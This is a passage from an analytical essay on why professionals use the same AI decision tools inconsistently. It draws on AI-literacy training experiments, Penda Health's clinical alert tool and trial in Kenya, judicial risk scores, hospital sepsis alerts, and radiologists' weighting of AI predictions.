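Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the effect of a short lesson on 36 high-school seniors in Estonia. About half, chosen at random, spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short general introduction. All of the students then solved eight math puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

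| | General introduction | Lesson on limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Standard deviation between students in accepting wrong advice | 33.7 points | 24.3 points |

The small drop in over-reliance could be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. Over eight puzzles, the students who had the lesson made an average of 3.4 mistakes in accepting or rejecting advice, and the others made 3.0. The lesson seems to have made the students who took it warier of ChatGPT without helping them tell good advice from bad. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports a similar result from image classification experiments, in which urging people to be skeptical tended to worsen their performance.

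The bottom row of the table matters more to an auditor. With only four wrong recommendations per student, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is what the students who had the lesson showed. Their behavior looks as if they all had the same inclination to accept wrong advice. The other students differed from one another by more than chance would explain. The lesson may have removed the inconsistency and left an error rate of almost one half, but with only 36 students, this could be due to chance.

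A longer lesson with practice worked better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how LLMs fail. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it and revised it. Two days later, they and classmates who hadn't attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts lacked necessary information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting a poor prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group's final scores were modestly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

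The workshop worked, but it probably made the pupils less consistent. By the formula used earlier for Bean and colleagues' participants, the chance that two pupils would treat the same poor prompt differently rose from 44% to 50%. The standard deviation of their final scores was also a little higher, at 3.9 points compared with 3.0. When most people make a mistake and a lesson corrects only some of them, the group becomes more mixed, so a manager who looked only at the spread would cancel a useful course. The result is less secure than one from a randomized trial, because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test.

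Writing prompts is probably the easier part to teach. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) reports that novices wrote clearer and better structured prompts after training, and that it made no significant difference which of three guidelines they learned. The training did not cover over-reliance.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments on automation bias, which includes following an automated system's wrong advice. They concluded that it affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. An experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey suggests a partial exception. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, they had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During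 training, some of them experienced the aid missing a fault, and the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced a miss later overlooked fewer of the faults that the aid missed, but they followed its wrong diagnoses as often as the others did.

If the same is true of the invented ward, showing the junior doctor a few patients whose sepsis the alert missed would encourage the doctor to keep looking for sepsis, but it would not stop the doctor from giving antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

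### How long does a lesson last?

None of these experiments measured whether people used the tool better months after a course. Puppart and Aru tested their students immediately, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* describes a randomized trial that followed up two weeks after a five-minute lesson, but only with an online questionnaire about what the doctors understood and used. The doctors who took the lesson also got access to ChatGPT, while the control group learned to search the literature, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the tool.

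Questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching people use AI. In the French school, pupils' self-reported familiarity with AI had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01). The Estonian students who had the lesson reported knowing more about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected twice as much good advice. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own results more.

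### Learning by doing

People may learn to use the tool well through practice, without a course. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used its chatbot, Claude, for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. The trade site PPC Land puts the difference in success at about 10% for people with at least six months' use. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model and the user's country.

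Learning is only one possible reason why longer-term users get better results. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the research, lists two others that Anthropic discusses. Early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot, and half succeed 80% of the time while the other half succeed 60% of the time. The average is 70%. If 40 of the stronger users and ten of the weaker ones are still using it after six months, the average is 76%, although nobody has learned anything.

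Studies that follow the same people over time show less improvement than we would expect if users were learning to use the tool well. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares conversations from two chatbots and finds mostly small changes, which rarely match across the two. Users of Bing Copilot narrowed the range of things they asked for by roughly 10% to 30%, while the less active users of WildChat broadened theirs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines about 140,000 conversations by some 8,000 people and finds that they settle into ways of phrasing requests as they gain experience. These habits may not be good ones, and the paper cautions designers against assuming that users are actively learning. People began to vary their phrasing again when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, which suggests that some of what they had learned, or been taught, applied only to the old model.

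Practice can also widen the gap between users. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians at Penda Health who had the AI came to make fewer common mistakes even before it warned them, but those who left the most serious warnings unresolved got worse again toward the end of the study.

### What would a successful course prove?

Suppose the safety committee sends a random half of its clinicians on a course, and afterward the trained clinicians all use the alert well. Then the divergence came from a lack of knowledge, but the design may still be at fault for being hard to learn. The length of the training needed helps show whether it is. One sentence above the text box would have told the physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed that they could paste in a whole case, at almost no cost to the maker. If a lesson that short removes the divergence, the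 design should have included it. A hint can't teach a skill that takes 20 hours to learn, so a long course that works where hints have failed is better evidence that the tool demands real expertise. Even then, the design is open to criticism if a rival's tool does the same job with an hour of teaching.

If people still use the tool differently after a good course, more training is unlikely to help. A lesson on the sepsis alert might explain that only nine of every 108 alerts concern a patient with sepsis. This would probably help the junior doctor, who orders antibiotics every time. The senior doctor already knows from experience that few alerts are correct, and the exact figure doesn't help anyone identify the nine patients with sepsis. Doctors would have to examine all 108 to find them, and a course can't reduce that work, although a more accurate model could.

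Advocates of training can object that none of these studies tests serious training, since doctors take years to learn to read a scan. This is a fair objection to the Estonian result, where the training was a four-minute text, and to any claim that training never works. It is a weaker objection to Qazi's trials, because 20 hours is far more training than most clinicians get. Goh and colleagues note that many health systems hand out chatbots with little or no training. Giving Vanderbilt's 2,400 clinicians a 20-hour course would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 people working full time for a year. Some of the course would need repeating whenever the model changed or people forgot what they had learned, as the FDA expects them to.

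The trials also used written cases, where mistakes harm nobody and the physician never learns how the patient fared. Real patients might make physicians more careful. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency sets in when several tasks compete for a person's attention. That is more typical of a hospital ward than of the trial in Pakistan, where physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and nothing else to do. So the simulated cases may well understate how often trained people follow bad advice.

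Working on a ward could still teach staff something a classroom can't, because they see the tool fail on their own patients. But Health Education England warns that people become less critical of a tool they use routinely, particularly when its failures are rare or go unreported. The junior doctor will learn that last week's patient had no infection only if someone at the hospital checks and passes it on.

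## How much depends on the workplace that deploys the tool?

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built an AI tool for its staff and found that they often ignored it. Penda redesigned the tool and coached the staff. Managers also checked how clinicians used it, told each one the result, and ranked them. Penda later took part in a randomized trial.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend another as supervised interns and then treat patients of all ages, often without a specialist to consult. Penda was largely the tool's maker as well as its deployer, because it wrote the instructions for the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and helped design the screens. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert has to choose between calling the maker and talking to its own staff, whereas Penda could change the software and the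 workplace at once. That was sensible management, but it makes it hard to tell which change worked.

### A button that clinicians could ignore

Penda introduced the tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a kind of advice, such as a full critique of the case or a one-paragraph summary. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that the share of visits in which clinicians used it rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Penda and OpenAI, reports adoption of about 60%. That figure may come from a later month or exclude some types of visit.

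The clinics all had the same button but used it at very different rates. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that in September 2024 clinicians used it in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at the Umoja 2 clinic. An average clinic had about 1,600 consultations a month, so chance would give its rate a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. But Penda has just six or seven clinicians per clinic, and a few enthusiasts could raise a clinic's average, so the gap doesn't show whether the clinics or the individual clinicians made the difference.

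Obong'o and colleagues also gathered the views of 42 staff. Six clinicians relied on the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it now and then, often to confirm a decision. Some complained of a slow network, which Penda, as the deployer, had to fix. Others complained that the tool sometimes recommended drugs that aren't available in Kenya and, in one example, misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Trust grew with training and support from colleagues. The researchers concluded that a tool that clinicians must choose to consult will miss the cases where they are wrongly confident.

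Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of them, the final notes did not reflect the advice. Clinicians adopted 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

The 58% figure is probably inflated. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the AI had mostly failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then carried on as planned would count as having followed harmful advice, although the AI had changed nothing. Following beneficial advice, by contrast, usually meant doing something new.

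### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a color. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a small bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

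Penda's main worry was alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because there are too many of them. In testing, if a clinician acknowledged a red alert while typing in another field, the tool could review the half-finished notes and issue another red alert. It also gave red alerts when parts of a patient's history were missing. The team thought these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have forced clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so the team set a more lenient threshold.

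Other problems came from the order in which people work. An early design ran the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In all, 57 clinicians had it and 49 worked without it. The software checked both groups' notes but showed the results only to the 57, so Penda could count how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, including alerts that nobody had seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended this way.

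Penda found that the alerts were changing almost nothing by comparing visits where clinicians saw them with visits where they were hidden. If it had looked only at the clinicians who saw alerts, it would have found that more than 60% of their visits ended without a red one, and might have concluded that most clinicians were paying attention.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so they looked for other reasons clinicians were ignoring them. Staff who shadowed clinicians in every clinic found that the software had slowed down as more people used it, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also reports that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. Some alerts made no sense locally, such as one for missing blood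 pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them, because at the time the alerts did not always appear and the software did not yet record acknowledgments. An audit that only counted unresolved alerts would not show whether the clinician had never seen the warnings or had read and dismissed them.

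### Coaching and rankings

On March 1 Penda began a campaign to get its clinicians to act on the alerts. Each clinic had a "peer champion", a respected colleague who showed the others how to use the tool and gave weekly coaching. In teaching sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which somebody had acted on a red alert. They also asked clinicians who wrote up their visits afterward to do so during the visit. Otherwise a patient could already have the medicine when the alert appeared, a problem that no change to the pop-up would have solved.

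Penda also told each clinician how many of their visits ended red and which decile that put them in among their colleagues. Their ranking surprised many of them. Managers publicly recognized the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The table compares clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Independent physicians judged the errors from the written records, without knowing which visits had involved the AI.

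| | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | fell to 20% |
| Visits that ended red, without the tool | 35–40% at the start | about 40% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in errors in taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Reduction in errors in choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |

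The 4.3% reduction in treatment errors before March 1 could be due to chance, while the 12.7% reduction afterward was statistically significant. That doesn't prove that the tool worked better in the later period. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The reduction in errors in choosing tests, by contrast, was slightly smaller in the later period.

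Even if the improvement is real, coaching is only one possible cause. The software had also become faster and gave fewer pointless alerts, and clinicians had practiced with it for a month. Penda could have separated these effects by coaching a random half of the clinicians who had the tool, which would have held the design fixed, but it coached them all. The length of the notes is some evidence that coaching helped. At first, clinicians with the tool wrote about 500 characters per visit and those without it wrote about 400. In the week of March 10, soon after the coaching began, the figures were 600 and 450.

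Clinicians still differed widely after the campaign. The clinician at the 10th percentile, among the most responsive, went from leaving 20% of visits red to leaving none, and the middle of the group also improved considerably. The clinicians who left the most visits red got worse again, so the gap between the extremes was growing when the study stopped. The researchers suspect these clinicians were generally disengaged. Across all clinicians, 35% of visits with the tool began with a red alert at the end of the study and 20% finished with one, so roughly half of the problems the tool first flagged were probably still there at the end of the visit.

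Ranking clinicians by their red alerts has its own risks. A typical clinician saw about 35 patients a week in the study. If 20% of visits end with a red alert, chance alone gives one clinician's weekly rate a standard deviation of about 7 points, so an unlucky week can put someone in the bottom tenth. Someone will always be in the bottom tenth, however well everybody is doing. Ranking also gives clinicians a reason to make the red disappear by any means, including writing whatever clears the alert. The reviewers saw only the records, so they can't rule out that some of the improvement was in the paperwork rather than the care.

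The color was related to treatment errors, which reviewers found in 68.1% of the visits that ended red for treatment and 33.6% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29.4% and 30.7%, so a manager who pressed clinicians to clear red alerts about tests would have wasted the clinicians' time.

Responding to alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, which amounts to about one fewer patient per hour. When the waiting room is full, a clinic's managers have to choose between hiring more people, accepting longer queues and letting clinicians skip some of the advice.

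### Does a good tool need a campaign?

OpenAI concluded from the Penda study that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and that implementation now matters most. That conclusion serves OpenAI's interests because it makes the customer responsible for most of what goes wrong. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who judged the errors, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Those physicians did not know who had the AI, which protects against the crudest form of bias but not against a favorable reading of the results.

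The argument for OpenAI's view is that the model stayed the same while the results improved. Many good medical tools also need supervision, and nobody thinks a surgical checklist is badly designed because a head nurse has to insist on it. But Penda changed much of the design to get those results, including when the check ran, how fast it responded and what counted as red. Penda is also unusually well equipped to deploy such a tool, with its own data team, years of experience with audits and electronic prompts, and the ability to follow more than 8,000 model calls a day. A tool that works only with that much help would fail in most clinics, and its maker should at least tell buyers how much help it needs.

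Comparing several organizations would help show whether inconsistent use comes from the workplace or the tool's design. If most of them got good results with ordinary effort and one did not, the problem would probably be that one workplace. It would be hard not to blame the design if all of them needed weekly coaching and individual rankings. The Penda study covers only one company, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

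### The trial

Four days after that study ended, researchers began a randomized trial of a nearly identical tool in Penda's 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

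After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though this difference could still be due to chance. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, clinicians with the AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients do worse at some clinics whoever treats them, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

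The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have detected only a large benefit. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Another, Alastair Denniston, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients need little treatment, so better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

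A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged that the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

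Ignored alerts can't account for most of that 71.6%. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts and the panel faulted 716 decisions, so in at least 484 of them the clinician had followed the advice at least in part. Some of these clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't record, since they had seen the patient and knew how many others were waiting. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. A panel would rate correct but unhelpful advice well, even though a busy clinician would do little with it. Still, unrecorded good reasons would have to be very common to explain most of the 716 decisions.

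Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to encourage people to use the tool, but the panel in their trial still gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had it. The earlier study measured different things, so comparing the two doesn't show that the tool works with a campaign and fails without one. In the earlier study, patients whose clinicians had the AI did not do significantly better, with 3.8% still unwell about a week later compared with 4.3% of the others. Both studies found better records, but neither showed that patients were healthier.

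The median consultation in the trial took 11 minutes with or without the AI, whereas the earlier study had found a gap of more than three minutes. The lack of a campaign may explain the difference, since clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts when nobody was coaching them. Or practice may have made them faster.

The trial's timing could also have hidden a benefit. If the researchers assigned clinicians without regard to the earlier study, about half of the group without the AI had just spent eleven weeks using it and learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged, which would have made the two groups more alike. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

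### Judges with the same score

American courts have used predictive tools for longer than Penda has, with much less coaching. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, must pay bail first or has to stay in jail. Many states give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. These scores come from simple formulas rather than LLMs, but they raise the same problem because professionals may follow or ignore a recommendation.

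Kentucky made the risk scores mandatory in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who measured this, said that judges were "going back to their prior ways". In a review of reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

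Kentucky's experience is a reason for caution about Penda's results, because they cover only seven weeks of coaching and people can keep up a habit for that long because a manager is watching.

Judges in the same state also differ by county. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that defendants went free without monetary conditions in 5% of cases in McCracken County and 68% in Martin County. The counties' defendants face different charges, which accounts for some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all 63 percentage points.

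Part of the explanation may be that judges expect to be blamed for bad outcomes. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that adding a recommendation to Kentucky's scores changed bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can shift blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The same reasoning applies on the invented ward, where giving unnecessary antibiotics after an alert is easier to defend than wrongly closing the alert.

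Pressure at work can also lead people to use a score only when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify harsh conditions. These judges had heavy caseloads, few resources, and a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and voters and reporters were watching them. *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of such tools in sentencing also varies widely, and that judges disagree about whether to use them at all.

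NBER's later paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a low-risk defendant and 54% of those to detain a high-risk one. They had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the charges and the defendant's mental health. Even so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% are a reason not to forbid all overrides, but a court would have to know which judges they are to use this finding.

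### When an alert becomes an order

Hospitals have more power over nurses than a state has over its judges, and some use it to require nurses to act on alerts. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the example of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids. The charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

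In an audit, Hart would count as a nurse who did not follow the alert. The software may have correctly identified the woman as at risk of sepsis. The danger came from the protocol, which made no exception for patients who couldn't tolerate the standard treatment. The hospital would not comment on the case but said its AI tools support staff judgment and do not replace it.

At UC Davis Health, nurses in a bone marrow transplant unit received vague alerts from a sensor on the patient's chest. Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, asked managers how quickly nurses had to respond and got few clear answers. Nurses who don't know how quickly to respond will each decide for themselves. UC Davis Health stopped using the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors, a conclusion that matched what Beebe had observed.

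Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be in danger. Kaiser Permanente says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team. Checking every alert is safer than obeying every alert, but it requires enough staff. If each check took ten minutes, staff on the invented ward would need 18 hours to check the 108 alerts for every 1,000 patients, and 16.5 of those hours would go to patients without sepsis. A well-staffed hospital might manage that, but nurses in a short-staffed one would start skipping checks, each using their own judgment. Nurses would then respond to the same alerts consistently in one hospital and inconsistently in the other.

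These are individual accounts, some from union representatives at a time when nurses were protesting about staffing and AI. They illustrate how a workplace can make a weak tool worse, though they can't show how common such problems are. Scientific American reports that many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a health record software company, and that later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than advertised. By then, hospitals had written it into their routines, so nurses had to deal with its errors. Epic says that the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a newer version performs better.

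Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, also takes suggestions for AI tools from its staff. A wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. According to Robbie Freeman, an executive there and former nurse, many staff use it, partly because that nurse enthusiastically trains others. This is an executive's account of the hospital's own project, but it fits Penda's experience with peer champions.

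Whether a hospital should copy Penda's campaign depends on how good the alerts are. In the trial, reviewers approved of about 22 red alerts for each one they considered unsafe or inappropriate, so there was good reason to press clinicians to take them seriously. On the invented ward, there are 11 false alerts for each correct one. If the safety committee ranked doctors by how few alerts they left unresolved, the junior doctor who orders antibiotics every time would come first and the senior doctor last, which would reward unnecessary treatment. The committee could start with Penda's comparison instead, hiding the alert from a random half of the doctors for a month and counting how many patients with sepsis get prompt treatment in each group. If there were no difference, the committee would know that the alert wasn't helping those patients, however the doctors were responding to it.

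## When is it right for people to use the same tool differently?

When Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give fluids to a patient with failing kidneys, he made his hospital's records less consistent and may have saved her from harm. Some inconsistent use is worth protecting, so a committee that tries to remove all of it could do harm. But careless nurses also depart from protocols, and an audit may not show which departures were careless.

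### Work as imagined and work as done

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes "work as imagined" from "work as done", which is what staff actually do. In slides for a talk, Hollnagel (2017) puts tool design, production planning and safety auditing under work as imagined, since all three rely on a picture of how people do the job. Work as done differs from work as imagined because time, staff, materials and information run short, and people adjust to what they have. Hollnagel calls this variability "inevitable, ubiquitous, and necessary". The adjustments are approximate, so they sometimes cause accidents, but they are also why everyday work usually goes well. Rankin, Lundberg and Woltjer, in *A Framework for Learning from Adaptive Performance*, describe nurses, air traffic controllers and fire chiefs who fill the gaps that plans leave.

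The maker of the sepsis alert on the invented ward imagined a doctor who sees the pop-up, walks to the bed and examines the patient. At three in the morning, the only doctor may be busy two floors away and instead phone the nurse to ask how the patient looks. The night nurse also adjusts how the tool is used by planning rounds from the list of scores, which may get the sickest patients seen sooner. An auditor would record both adjustments as deviations from the manual.

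An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, warns against treating the imagined version of the work as the correct one. People who do so tend to notice deviations in only one direction. For example, an auditor might count the checks that nurses skipped and miss the ones they added. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper by Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite, recommends that organizations keep most of their existing ways of investigating failures but also study frequent events and what goes right. The safety committee could look at an ordinary week of alerts as well as the week in which a patient died.

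Hollnagel's account doesn't help the committee decide which adaptations to stop, because it explains both good and bad results by the same variability. The senior doctor who closes every pop-up has adapted to 99 false alarms in every 108, but a patient with sepsis could die because the doctor closed a correct alert.

### Warranted and unwarranted differences

Health researchers have a test for which differences in treatment to remove. John Wennberg, who spent decades comparing how often Americans in different regions received the same treatments, calls a variation unwarranted if neither the patients' illnesses nor their preferences explain it (*Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, 2002). *Addressing unwarranted variation* (2014), a literature review, cites a later definition under which medical evidence can also justify a variation.

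Wennberg's examples show why the cause of a variation matters. Almost every suitable patient should get a beta blocker, a heart drug, after a heart attack. Among regions with leading heart hospitals, 83% of ideal candidates got one in the best region and less than 40% in the worst. But a patient with early breast cancer can reasonably choose to have either the whole breast or only the tumor removed, so treatment rates should differ where patients' wishes differ. In practice, doctors' opinions often determine the treatment. People in New Haven were more than twice as likely as people in Boston to have heart bypass surgery, although the two populations were well matched.

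Other care depends on what is available. Across regions served by hospitals with a high reputation for care of the elderly, specialist consultations in the last six months of life ranged from fewer than four per patient to 23. Wennberg attributes most such differences to the local supply of doctors and beds.

The test can be adapted to AI tools. A difference in use is warranted if it follows from the case, from evidence about how well the tool works on such cases, or from the wishes of the person the tool serves. A doctor passes the test if they ignore a sepsis alert because a dying patient has declined further antibiotics, or discount it for patients recovering from surgery because the hospital's own figures show that it performs badly on them. A doctor who ignores the alert because pop-ups are irritating fails the test.

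Hollnagel and Wennberg would probably disagree about a nurse on a short-staffed ward who checks only half the alerts. To Hollnagel, this is an adjustment that keeps the ward running. By Wennberg's test, the resulting difference in care is unwarranted, because a patient's chance of getting checked depends on how many nurses are on duty. Both can be right, since Wennberg's test applies to the patient's care, not the nurse's conduct. The nurse may have done as well as possible on that shift, but the hospital should still remove the difference by hiring more staff or reducing the number of alerts.

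One rule helps to apply the test. *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* quotes the idea that health services should "hold on to variation across patients" and limit variation across clinicians. The two doctors on the invented ward do the reverse. The junior doctor orders antibiotics after every alert and the senior doctor never does, so neither adjusts to differences between patients, and two similar patients get different care depending on who is on duty. If both doctors examined each patient and acted on about nine alerts in 108, each doctor's response would vary widely between patients, but the two would mostly agree with each other.

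The test can also mislead. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* objects that Wennberg's "unwarranted" category contains whatever the recognized explanations leave over. An auditor who sees only the chart may classify a doctor's sound judgment as unwarranted because nobody recorded that the patient was sitting up and eating lunch. Some differences also do no harm. Siden and colleagues found no link between physicians' styles of using GPT-4 and their scores, so a hospital would gain little by imposing one style.

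### What the radiologist knows and the AI doesn't

People have the best reason to depart from an AI's output when they have relevant information it wasn't given. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus if the patient has pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough. A classifier given only the image can't take the cough into account.

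Agarwal and colleagues ran the radiology experiment that Yu and colleagues later reanalyzed. Radiologists read X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history brought their judgments about 4% closer to the verdict of five specialists, but the specialists had also seen it, which may have favored the readers who had it. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each had information that the other lacked.

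The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate. To find out what went wrong, the researchers used the multiplication rule for odds with two exponents added:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score is when the finding is present than when it is absent. The model raises this strength to the power b and the radiologist's prior odds to the power d. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% and the AI supplies independent evidence with a strength of 4. The radiologist should move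 to 50%, but with these exponents moves only to about 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight doesn't explain the lack of benefit by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, even if not far enough, is still better off than one without the AI. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had looked at the same image. Suppose a finding appears in 10% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance of the finding at 40%. The AI puts it at 30%. Because that is well above 10%, it looks like more cause for concern, and by the estimated formula the radiologist rises to about 50%. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same shadow, which is probably a reason to come down. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, but the researchers calculate that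 they should have lowered it.

Gains and losses almost cancel out in the average. The AI brought the radiologists 11 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict for about a quarter of the readings, but moved them 3 or 4 points further away for the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to properly combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A hospital that followed this advice would deliberately use the same AI differently for different patients, depending on how confident the AI was. This difference would be warranted because it would rest on evidence about the tool.

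The experiment supports a professional's right to disagree with an AI, but gives no reason to assume that a particular disagreement is sound. Penda Health's clinicians also had information about their patients that the software lacked, but reviewers still judged most of their decisions about its advice unjustified.

### When everyone follows the tool

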